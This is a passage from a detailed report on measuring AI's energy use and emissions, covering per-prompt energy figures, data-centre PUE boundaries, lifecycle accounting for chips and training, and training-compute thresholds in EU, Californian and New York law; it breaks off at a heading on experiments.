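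Garland and Heneghan estimate how far the median and mean energy per request can differ. Their model draws requests at random from six kinds of task, such as general chat, long documents, coding and deep problem solving, and calculates each request's energy use from the length of its input and output. In the model, the median is 0.297 Wh and the mean is 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times as much. The tenth of requests that use the most electricity account for about 60 percent of the total.

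These figures are calculated rather than metered. They assume that servers run at 70 percent of their rated power, and varying that assumption across the paper's test range of 40 to 90 percent would change the results by more than a factor of two. The mix of tasks is also illustrative. The skew is harder to doubt, since Google's staff saw it in their own data and gave it as their reason for not using the mean.

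### Long reasoning, agents and video

A prompt is a poor unit partly because answers vary so much in length. A model handles a request in two steps. It reads the whole input, which engineers call prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, which they call decode. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that decode dominates and that energy rises almost in a straight line with the length of the answer:

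energy in joules = 1.72 × number of tokens written − 6.48.

On that test system, an answer of 500 tokens takes 854 joules, or 0.24 Wh, and an answer of 5,000 tokens takes 2.4 Wh. The shorter answer matches Google's median by coincidence, because the study counts only the GPU. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, and users often never see them, so a user may read the same three sentences whether the model generated 500 tokens or 5,000.

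*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) measured energy per prompt on a consumer graphics card. A model with half a billion parameters used 98.6 joules, while a model with four billion parameters and its reasoning mode on used 3,590 joules, more than 36 times as much. The paper attributes the gap to reasoning, but the larger model wrote just under four times as many tokens (about 1,970 against 515). It also used more than nine times as much energy per token, largely because of its size. Long reasoning uses a lot of energy, but this comparison can't show how much because it changes the model and the length of the answer together.

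As Mytton notes, the number of tokens grows as a conversation continues, so the tenth prompt can use more energy than the first even if the question is just as short. Software can reduce this effect by saving and reusing some of the earlier computation.

Agents weaken the link between prompts and computing further. An agent that receives one instruction may call the model many times to plan, search, use tools and check its own work, and the company may count this as one prompt or fifty. In a scenario for 2030, Garland and Heneghan expect about twice as many model calls as visible messages. They calculate that an institution that multiplies a published "typical" figure by its staff's and students' visible prompts would underestimate its electricity use by a factor of 3.4 today and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use. Elsewhere in the paper, they estimate that scaling up a single median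 produces an error of a factor of two to six, so these multiples are best treated as rough.

For a university with 20,000 students, the paper estimates 2026 use at 17.3 megawatt-hours a year, with a plausible range of 3.1 to 47.1. Its 2030 scenario gives 287.4, with a range of 41.5 to 830.7. A university could narrow these ranges if its supplier disclosed how much energy each type of task uses, as the paper recommends.

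Energy per prompt is not a useful average when the prompts include video generation. A request for a ten-second clip and a question about the capital of France each count as one prompt, but their energy use differs so much that an average over the two describes neither. No large provider appears to have published a metered figure for generating a video, and Google's study excludes video.

Energy per token adjusts for the length of an answer but, like the AI Act's inference benchmark, doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs to complete a task. Energy per completed task is therefore more useful to a buyer. For a planner, the provider's total energy use and total number of requests are enough. Separate totals for text, agents and video would keep a shift between them from being mistaken for a change in efficiency.

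### A figure without a boundary

In June 2025, two months before Google's paper, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain how the figure was measured or what it included, an omission that Elsworth and colleagues criticize. United Nations University's *A Data-Driven Look at AI's Growing Environmental Footprint* also contrasts the two companies in this way.

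Altman didn't say what his figure of 0.34 Wh covers. If it covers only the accelerators, Google's ratio of 1.72 between total and accelerator energy would put the full figure at about 0.58 Wh, more than twice Google's 0.24 Wh. If it already covers everything, the same ratio implies that the accelerators use about 0.20 Wh. It is also unclear what Altman meant by "average". If he meant the mean over all queries, ChatGPT might well use less energy per query than Gemini, whose mean Google hasn't published. Headlines that rank the two companies by these figures therefore have no basis.

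Estimates from outside the companies cover a much wider range. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a GPT-3.5 query, a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt, and a range of 1.83 to 6.95 Wh from the EcoLogits calculator for a short, 50-token answer. Garland and Heneghan cite a median of 0.31 Wh from Microsoft Research.

Differences in models and assumptions explain some of this, but measurements of the same model also differ. Two benchmarks of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters imply about 0.28 Wh and 1.7 Wh per prompt, a sixfold difference. The most likely cause is batching, which means processing many requests on the same chips at once. A GPU that handles one request at a time still draws much of its full power but produces only a fraction of the output. The AI Energy Score, a public ranking of models,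 tests them one request at a time to make results easy to compare, while the ML.ENERGY benchmark simulates the traffic of a real service.

*Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) likewise names inconsistent boundaries as a reason why public figures differ by more than a factor of ten, and finds that small test set-ups tend to overstate the energy use of large services. A narrow boundary understates it. A benchmark that counts only the GPU leaves out about 40 percent of the energy Google measured, but if it also runs one request at a time, it may still report several times what a busy service uses. An early test of the open model BLOOM, run without batching, measured 4 Wh per prompt even though it left out idle machines and cooling. Google's figure was far lower despite its wider boundary. Readers therefore need to know the load on the machines as well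 as the boundary before comparing two figures.

Nobody outside the companies appears to have metered the energy use of a leading commercial model, in 2025 or since. Google's figure fell by a factor of 33 in one year, so it is little guide to an assistant's energy use eighteen months later. This is especially so because more of the assistant's work may consist of long reasoning and agents' tasks, which use more energy.

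### The boundary inside PUE

Any per-answer figure that includes the building's overhead depends on PUE, and PUE depends on what the operator counts as IT equipment. If the hypothetical data centre replaces room fans that use 5 GWh with equivalent fans inside the racks, its PUE falls from 1.20 to 1.14 and its EU energy grade rises from B to A, even though it saves no electricity. Moving 4.4 GWh, a little over a fifth of the building's overhead, would have been enough to reach grade A.

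Its water grade can also improve, because WUE has the same denominator. If the site takes in a constant 21 million litres of fresh water a year, its WUE falls from 0.21 to 0.20 litres per kilowatt-hour and its grade rises from C to B.

An operator may be able to lower its PUE without new equipment by letting the computer room run warmer. The chillers then use less electricity and the fans inside the servers use more. Chiller electricity counts as overhead and fan electricity counts as IT use, so PUE falls whether total electricity use falls or rises.

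The relabelling can also distort estimates of the energy an answer uses. Say a model in this building uses 0.20 Wh of IT energy per answer. Multiplying by the old PUE of 1.20 gives 0.24 Wh. After the change, the IT energy is 0.21 Wh and the PUE is 1.14, so the total is still 0.24 Wh. But a researcher who measures 0.20 Wh on a server without the new fans and multiplies it by the new PUE gets 0.23 Wh, because the measurement excludes the fans and the new PUE no longer counts them as overhead. A developer who estimates training energy for the AI Act with a PUE from the building's operator could make the same mistake in good faith.

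How easily an operator can do this under EU law depends on where the meter is. Under the European Commission's 2024 regulation, operators measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that protects servers from power cuts. Sites without a UPS may measure at the power distribution unit or at a point they specify themselves. The IT meter would also count electricity used by room fans wired to the same UPS as the servers, and the regulation's metering instructions do not mention subtracting it. The rack-level meter in the July 2026 draft would exclude room fans but still include any fans inside the racks. Operators must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, so an inspector could reconstruct how the energy was measured.

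These shifts matter more where a data centre must meet a PUE limit to be built. Mereu reports that new data centres in the Netherlands must have a PUE of 1.2 or less. A site that uses 124 GWh in total, including 100 GWh for IT, would fail with a PUE of 1.24. Moving fans that use 4 GWh into its racks would lower its PUE to 1.19, and it would pass.

PUE can also get worse when a site saves electricity. Suppose the invented data centre installs chips that do the same work with half the energy. IT energy falls from 100 to 50 GWh, but overhead falls only from 20 to 15 GWh because some of the lighting and power losses don't depend on the load. The site now uses 65 GWh instead of 120, yet its PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.30 (65 ÷ 50), which is a C. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises the EU label for leaving out the efficiency of the IT equipment.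 In Google's breakdown, cooling and power losses are only 8 percent of a prompt's energy, so even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would save 0.02 Wh. Better models cut the median prompt's energy by a factor of 23 in a year.

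## Which stages of a model's life should count, and who should report them?

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt leaves out everything that happened before the prompt arrived, including chip manufacture and model training. An early attempt to count such stages looked at BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained in France in 2022. Training used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). On France's low-carbon grid, that caused emissions of 24.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming.

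Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat then added the manufacture of the hardware and the electricity the cluster used while idle. This doubled the total to 50.5 tonnes, the upper figure that Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) give for BLOOM in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*. AlgorithmWatch's *Just Measure It* (2023) used the doubling to argue that developers who disclose only a single training cycle give an incomplete picture. Even the larger total leaves out other computing the project did on that cluster, since the final run took only 31 percent of the whole, according to López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*. Neither total includes BLOOM's use after training.

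### Making the chips

If hardware manufacturing doesn't count, a firm can lower its reported footprint by scrapping working chips for slightly more efficient ones. The argument for leaving manufacturing out is that its share of the climate effect is small and the data on it are poor.

The share of a chip's emissions that comes from making it depends on how its electricity is counted. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) assessed five of Google's TPUs from raw materials to disposal, assuming a working life of six years. For the newest, embodied emissions, which cover manufacture, transport and a share of the data centre building, come to 692 kg of CO2e per chip. Electricity adds 5,759 kg at the average emissions of the grids Google uses, or 2,141 kg if Google's clean-energy purchases count. Embodied emissions are therefore 11 percent of the total under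 the first method and 24 percent under the second. A rule that left out any source below 15 percent of the total would exclude them under the first method but not the second.

A stage's share of carbon emissions is also a poor guide to its share of other environmental damage. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025), in *More than Carbon*, took apart an Nvidia A100, analysed which elements it contains and calculated sixteen kinds of environmental impact. In their estimate for training GPT-4, electricity and the rest of the use phase caused 96 percent of the climate effect, but manufacture caused 94 percent of the toxicity to humans and 81 percent of the nutrient pollution in fresh water. A regulator who left out manufacture because of its small climate effect would miss most of both. The assumed 57 million GPU-hours came from unofficial sources, so the totals are doubtful. The shares are more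 reliable, because the electricity and the hardware assigned to the run both grow in proportion to GPU-hours.

The data are improving, but estimates for a single chip still differ several times over. The BLOOM researchers used a placeholder of 150 kg per GPU. Schneider and colleagues point out that its original source called the figure arbitrary. Google's own chips range from 208 to 585 kg each, without the host computer. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) assumed 463 kg for an Nvidia H100, an eighth of the estimate for a server with eight of them.

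Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated manufacturing emissions for Nvidia workstation cards released since 2013 from their specifications:

kg of CO2e per card = 1.97 × chip area in cm² + 1.84 × memory in gigabytes + 33.4.

For an H100, which has a chip of 8.14 cm² and 80 gigabytes of memory, this gives about 197 kg, three quarters of it from the memory. The true figure is probably higher, because the chip's emissions factor comes from Intel processors made in 2016 and 2017 with an older process, and finer processes emit more per square centimetre.

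Morand and colleagues found that carbon per card rose over the period while the depletion of metals stayed roughly flat. Carbon rose because the chips got larger and the cards carried much more memory. The flat result for metals comes largely from their model, which gives every card the same fixed amount for its circuit board, casing and heat sink. For an H100, that fixed amount is more than 99 percent of the metal depletion, so the model could hardly have shown a trend. Metals are also a reason to count the whole server. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that power supplies cause most of the resource depletion from manufacturing a server, so a boundary around the GPU would leave most of it out.

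Nvidia recently began publishing carbon footprint sheets for its newest products. Morand and colleagues welcome them but criticise such sheets because outsiders can't follow the method. The sheets would still be a better starting point for a rule than another placeholder.

### Buildings and disposal

A data centre building lasts about twenty years and may house several generations of chips. In Google's figures, construction adds 59 to 218 kg of emissions per chip. That is under 2 percent of the chip's lifetime emissions if its electricity is counted at the grid average, and about 4 percent if Google's clean-energy purchases are taken into account. A model's footprint can leave construction out because the amount is small and any share assigned to the model would depend on guesses about the building's later tenants. There is still a reason to count these emissions elsewhere, since those from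 concrete and steel occur now, during a construction boom, and spreading them over twenty years hides that. The simplest solution is for the building's owner to report them once, in the year of construction.

Lenoir, Valdivia and colleagues, in *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* (2026), call it somewhat paradoxical that data-centre reporting under the EU directive leaves out server manufacturing, even though the directive tells member states to consider the life cycle of buildings.

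Disposal is the stage with the weakest data. López-Rauhut and colleagues left it out because they found no reliable figures, and Morand and colleagues stopped at the factory gate. Schneider and colleagues included the transport of retired equipment, but the three embodied items they list for each chip add up to the embodied total, so any carbon from disposal is too small to show in their figures. That supports leaving disposal out of carbon totals, but it doesn't measure toxic waste, which depends on where old servers go and who takes them apart. An owner can't easily calculate that harm but knows how many servers it retired and who collected them, and a regulator could ask for those records.

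### Data, experiments and failed runs

The best evidence on development before a final training run comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full. Its researchers measured GPU power at sub-second intervals and kept records of both development and final runs. Morrison, Na and colleagues studied a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that includes reasoning models.

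| Stage | Earlier models (2025 study), tonnes CO2e | Olmo 3 (2026 study), tonnes CO2e |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data | Not counted | 675 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 159 | 2,757 |
| Final training runs | 312 | 647 |
| Hardware manufacture | 22 | 172 |
| Total | 493 | 4,251 |

The 2026 study reports a total roughly eight times the earlier one and attributes the increase to larger models and a process with more steps. Part of the increase comes from a wider boundary. In 2025 the researchers counted only the GPUs and the building's overhead, while in 2026 they multiplied GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other IT equipment. With the same multiplier, the earlier total would be about 840 tonnes and the increase about fivefold.

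The two studies also give different figures for development's share in 2025. The 2026 paper reports that development took about 50 percent of total computing that year. The 2025 paper reported that development had about half the impact of final training, or a third of the two combined. By that figure, the share rose from a third to 82 percent of GPU-hours, a larger increase than the 2026 paper reports.

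Data preparation used to mean collecting and cleaning text, and nobody seems to have published a good measurement of it for a large model. López-Rauhut and colleagues excluded it for lack of information. Developers now also use a lot of computing to generate training examples with models. For Olmo 3, generating these examples caused more emissions than all the final training runs, although the figure of 675 tonnes is rough. It is exactly the result of applying the overhead and grid factors of its developer's Texas data centre to the Tennessee supercomputer that did the work. The boundary needs to include generated data wherever it comes from. Otherwise a developer could leave out the electricity by buying the examples from another firm, whose accounts would show it as ordinary inference.

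One reason to count experiments is that a model can't exist without them, but they rarely belong to one model. An experiment that fails this year may save a run next year, and a laboratory that copies a published recipe has few experiments to report because someone else ran them.

López-Rauhut and colleagues had access to logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. The project used about 5 GWh and caused 319 tonnes of CO2e. The final runs took less than 4 percent of the computing. Design and tuning took 71 percent, debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent, and ablations (tests that remove or change one component to see its effect) and safety analyses together took 11 percent. The final run took 15.5 percent of the computing used for Moshi's language model, which has a fairly standard design, and 0.9 percent of the computing used for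 the component that turns sound into tokens. The laboratory was new and the design unusual, so 4 percent is probably low for the industry. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, cited by Morrison, Smith and Strubell, estimated from financial disclosures that final runs take 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three large AI companies.

The same logs could help set a cut-off for reporting. Excluding the language model, runs larger than about one GPU working for a month made up 13 percent of runs but used 89 percent of the computing. A rule that required reports only for runs above that size would spare developers thousands of entries and omit about a tenth of the total. Developers could get around it by splitting long runs into short ones, so the rule would also need to cap the excluded runs' share of all GPU-hours, which a cluster's scheduling software can record.

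The EU's Model Documentation Form doesn't specify whether training includes experiments, so the developer of Olmo 3 could enter either 1,900 megawatt-hours for the final runs or 12,000 for everything. That gap is more than sixfold, much larger than any that comes from disagreement over where to measure the energy. Reporting the final runs and the development work on separate lines would remove the ambiguity, and would let regulators compare models by their final runs and laboratories by their development work.

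### Fine-tuning

After the main training run, developers train a model further so that it follows instructions or reasons at length. Counting only the final runs makes this stage look too small to matter. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, those runs used 98 megawatt-hours, against 1,515 for the base model. Those runs still used 17 times as much electricity as the final runs for the version without long reasoning. Most of the electricity went into reinforcement learning, in which the model writes huge numbers of trial answers and learns from the ones that pass a check.

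Including experiments, reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours over the whole project, nearly as many as all the final runs together. More than nine tenths of those hours went to development. A cut-off that excludes fine-tuning because the final run is small would therefore omit one of the larger parts of the total, which is likely to grow as developers train models to act as agents.

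### Inference and the Mistral study

Answering requests may take more than 90 percent of the computing in a large language model's life, according to estimates that Kim and colleagues cite. Excluding it would therefore omit most of a popular model's footprint. The argument for excluding it is that a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download can't see how often people use it.

Morrison, Na and colleagues simulated how many answers a model would have to give before the emissions from answering matched those from training. For their 7-billion-parameter model, the result was 20.9 billion answers if all requests arrived at once and the GPU could process them together. With one request a second, it was 1.05 billion, about a twentieth as many. The simulation counted only the GPU's active work, and the training figure left out development experiments, so both sides of the comparison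 are too low.

The French developer Mistral AI published a study of its Large 2 model in July 2025. It prepared the study with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency ADEME, and two other consultancies reviewed it. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a total of 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and 660 kg of antimony equivalent, a measure of how far a product depletes scarce metals and minerals. A 400-token answer from Mistral's assistant accounts for 1.14 grams of CO2e, 45 millilitres of water and 0.16 milligrams of antimony equivalent, excluding the user's device. The figures include server manufacturing, though Mistral had to approximate the share from GPUs.

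It isn't clear what the total covers. In one sentence, Mistral describes it as both the footprint of training and the impact "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* describes it as training plus 18 months of operation. That can't be literally right, because Large 2 had been public for only about six months by January 2025, the date of the figures.

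Mistral's figures limit how much the ambiguity matters for carbon. If the total does include answers, it can cover at most 4.1 billion of them, because that many would account for all 660 kg of antimony equivalent. At 1.14 grams each, they would cause 4,700 tonnes of CO2e, or 23 percent of the total. At least three quarters of the carbon would then come from training and other work, provided the assistant's per-answer figures hold for the model's use generally. On the same assumptions, answers could account for up to two thirds of the water and all of the metal use.

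### Dividing training among the answers

A buyer who wants one figure per answer has to divide the training footprint by the number of answers the model will ever give. Suppose a developer's final run causes 1,000 tonnes of CO2e and its experiments another 4,000, and that running the model for one answer causes 0.1 grams. With a tonne equal to a million grams, the footprint of an answer is:

| Training footprint counted | Spread over 1 billion answers | Spread over 10 billion answers |
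|---|---|---|
| Final run only (1,000 tonnes) | 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1 g | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 g |
| Final run and experiments (5,000 tonnes) | 5.0 + 0.1 = 5.1 g | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 g |

A developer that leaves out four fifths of its model's training footprint and forecasts one billion answers reports 1.1 grams per answer. A competitor that counts the whole footprint but forecasts ten billion answers reports 0.6 grams. The competitor looks better even though its more complete boundary includes five times as much of the training footprint, and nobody can prove its forecast wrong until the model is retired.

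Overestimating how many answers a model will give also leaves some emissions unassigned. If the developer spreads 1,000 tonnes over a forecast ten billion answers but retires the model after two billion, it has assigned only 200 tonnes. The other 800 tonnes appear in no answer's footprint, though ISO 14044 requires the shares to add up to the total.

AlgorithmWatch proposed that providers calculate figures for low, middle and high use before launch, then compare them with actual use. This would show buyers how much of the figure is forecast. A stricter option is to divide the training total only by the number of answers the model has already given. The figure would then start very high and fall every month. In the example, it is 10 grams from training per answer after the first 100 million answers. Developers would object, with some reason, because every new model would look worse than the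 one it replaces.

A regulator interested in totals would do better not to divide training emissions among answers. The developer would report the 1,000 or 5,000 tonnes in the year they occur, and whoever runs the model would report the electricity used for answers. Mistral recommends mandatory reporting of the absolute impact of training and the marginal impact of an answer, with the ratio of inference to the whole life cycle optional. The first two figures don't require a forecast of how many answers the model will give, but a regulator would also need the actual number of answers to calculate a total.

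### Dividing the hardware

Chips raise a similar problem, because their useful life is also a forecast. If manufacturing a chip emits 600 kg of CO2e, that comes to 23 grams an hour over a three-year life, or 11 grams an hour over a six-year life. If the chip produces 1,000 answers an hour, manufacturing adds 0.023 grams to each answer in the first case and 0.011 grams in the second, compared with 0.1 grams for electricity. Doubling the assumed life therefore cuts the footprint of an answer by about a tenth. The forecast of use in the previous example changed it more than fivefold, so regulators should address that forecast first.

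The assumed hardware lifetime matters more for a firm with clean electricity. For Google's newest TPU, embodied impacts are 24 percent of the total over six years when Google's clean-energy purchases are counted, but would be 39 percent over three years. Google assumes six years, while the Allen Institute and López-Rauhut and colleagues assume four.

Idle hours are easier to miss. The Allen Institute's researchers divide a GPU's 463 kg of manufacturing emissions by every hour in four years, which gives 13 grams per hour. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume that hardware works 60 percent of the time, which would raise the figure for the same GPU to 22 grams per working hour. If the GPU does stand idle for 40 percent of its life and every user counts only 13 grams per hour of use, no user counts the remaining 185 kg.

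Companies avoid these choices in their annual accounts by following the GHG Protocol's corporate standard, under which they record a chip's whole manufacturing footprint in the year they buy it. Schneider and colleagues use this to explain why manufacturing made up about 32 percent of Google's reported corporate emissions in 2023 but only about 25 percent of a TPU's lifetime emissions. Google was buying hardware faster than it was retiring it, and its corporate total also includes products unrelated to AI. Both methods are valid, but a regulator who added the hardware emissions in a company's accounts to those in its models' footprints would count them twice.

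### When one firm trains, another hosts and a third deploys

Suppose a developer rents computers in the invented data centre and trains a model there, using 12 GWh including the building's overhead. The emissions from that electricity are scope 1 for the power station, scope 2 for the data centre and scope 3 for the developer. If an insurance company then pays to use the model in its customer service, some of the same emissions also count as its scope 3 emissions.

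Each account is reasonable for the firm that keeps it, since each firm could choose a different supplier. But adding the host's report to the developer's gives 24 GWh, when the meter recorded 12. Avoiding this double counting mostly requires deciding which report to use. To measure national electricity demand, the regulator adds up the hosts' reports and ignores their customers', but for a model's footprint it uses the developer's figure instead of the host's.

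Gaps are harder to fix than double counting, which can be corrected by subtraction. The Model Documentation Form has an "N/A" clause because a developer may not get an energy reading from its host. Kyutai rented extra computers for three months at an unspecified location, and López-Rauhut and colleagues had to leave that work out. Lenoir and colleagues note that the EU asks data centre operators for less information when tenants bring their own servers. They also cite a French government estimate that 53 percent of the country's digital use runs in data centres abroad. Data centres in other EU countries fall under the same reporting rules, but Lenoir and colleagues add that a substantial part of Europeans' digital use takes place outside the Union, where the rules don't apply.

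The most workable division gives each figure to the firm that already holds the record.

| Firm | What it reports | Why it is the right source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Emissions, water and metals for each model of chip | It sees its factories and suppliers |
| Host | Metered electricity and water for each large customer, and the age and working hours of the hardware | It owns the meters and usually the servers |
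| Developer | GPU-hours for data generation, experiments, final runs and fine-tuning | It knows which run served which model |
| Deployer that runs the model itself | Number and type of requests | It sees the users |

The host would pass its energy readings to the developer, who would put them in the model's report and name the host, so an inspector could match the two. The insurance company would report nothing, because the firm that runs the model for it already counts the requests. Regulators could even exempt a small deployer that ran a model on its own servers and still capture most of the total.

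Most chip factories are outside Europe and the United States, so European and US regulators would have to make data from those factories a condition of selling the chips. Data centre hosts will also resist reporting each customer's use, since the figures could reveal a client's plans. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that data centres with many clients could begin by reporting use by sector. That would help with energy planning, but it wouldn't show how much of a building's electricity went to a particular model.

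### Models built on open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), other people can adapt it without asking. Meta reported 2,290 tonnes of CO2e for the main training of its Llama 3 models. A full fine-tuning run of 500 GPU-hours would emit about 0.2 tonnes by the Allen Institute's factors. A report on the adapted model that covers only that run leaves out almost all the emissions from training it. But if the report for every adapted model includes all of Llama 3's main training, the same 2,290 tonnes are counted each time.

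The solution is for Meta to report the base model's use once, and for anyone who adapts it to report only what they added and name the model they started from. Raza and colleagues propose a similar voluntary scheme, in which each model's public description includes a short record of its hardware, hours, location and the model it was built from, and a dashboard adds up the records.

Their argument that adaptations need tracking because together they rival the base model's training compute is much weaker. They cite 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3 at 1 to 500 GPU-hours each, and estimate that together these take 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. But even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 derivatives would take 73,000 GPU-hours, about 1 percent of the original training. Matching it would take more than 15,000 adaptations of that size. There may be that many, since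 most go undocumented, but the cited figures are not evidence for it.

Requiring a report for every small adaptation would take a lot of effort and yield little information. A reporting threshold in GPU-hours would exempt hobbyists but still cover firms that retrain open models on a large scale. Running downloaded models is a bigger gap in reporting than adapting them, because nobody has a count of how often people do it. When a model runs in a large data centre, the host's meter records the electricity, but on a laptop or office server that electricity is only part of the household's or company's total bill.

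## What counts as the compute used to train a model?

Laws in the European Union, California and New York place safety duties on developers of AI models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Lawmakers chose this measure as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and therefore for the harm it might cause. California's law, for example, aims to prevent catastrophes such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

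A rule that uses training compute to judge a model's abilities needs a different boundary from an energy rule. A failed experiment uses electricity, so it belongs in an energy account, but it may add nothing to the finished model's abilities. The number of operations is also a poor guide to electricity use. Performing 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would take about 7,400 megawatt-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips and about 3,900 on the newer H100, assuming the chips draw their rated power and reach half their peak speed.

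The difference matters because the AI Act lets developers estimate training energy from the computing resources they used. Developers who based that estimate on the FLOP figure they calculate for the threshold would carry over the figure's exclusions, and could leave out most of their experiments.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the model's design. To process a token, a computer multiplies by each of the model's parameters and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. In training it then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, at about twice the cost. The total is six operations per parameter per token:

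training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives a figure of 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their network for each token, so the developer should enter only the active parameters.

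The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to an unnamed language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. The chip's peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50 percent:

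(370,000 × 3,600 seconds) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest of these numbers for an outsider to know. Erben and colleagues put it between 20 and 60 percent for language models, which would give estimates from 2.6 to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the same model.

When Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission lets providers use any method if they judge the estimate accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. Two honest estimates can therefore differ by more than the permitted error, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to report the lower one. Erben and colleagues recommended that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which would stop developers from choosing between them.

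### What each law includes

The EU has two thresholds for training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. Providers have to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. They may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

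For the higher threshold, a provider adds up "cumulative" compute, which in principle includes everything that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. For the lower threshold, the provider counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters, so the same model can have two correct totals. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

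A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could add more compute than the systemic-risk threshold without taking on a provider's duties. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for modifying a model with systemic risk is instead a third of that threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach a third today but expects more to in the future.

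California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definition mentions neither synthetic data nor experiments. It includes integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching from floating-point arithmetic, whereas the EU Act refers only to floating-point operations.

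As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. It also covered models made from them by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a larger one) if the computing for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Amendments signed in March 2026 kept the 10^26 figure but removed the cost test and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Like California, New York now defines large frontier developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

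An omnibus law amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026), but the training-compute threshold was still 10^25 FLOP when *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the rules in September. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The note gave a lower priority to the method for estimating energy use, according to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The EU may therefore adopt a binding definition of training compute well before one of training energy. The US federal government currently has no threshold. It revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP.

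### The hard cases

The Commission's guidelines and the proposal by Erben and colleagues handle several kinds of computation differently.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and discarded runs | Left out if only people learned from them | Left out |
| Trial answers in reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule seems to include them | Included |
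| Private synthetic data | Included, along with rejected samples | Left out, because other models could reuse it |
| Public synthetic data | Left out | Left out |
| Training of the large model used in distillation | Left out | Left out |
| Merged models | Added together | Added together, with a shared base included once |
| Reward models that score answers in training | Their own training left out | Their own training usually left out |
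| Answers to users after release | Left out | Left out |

#### Experiments

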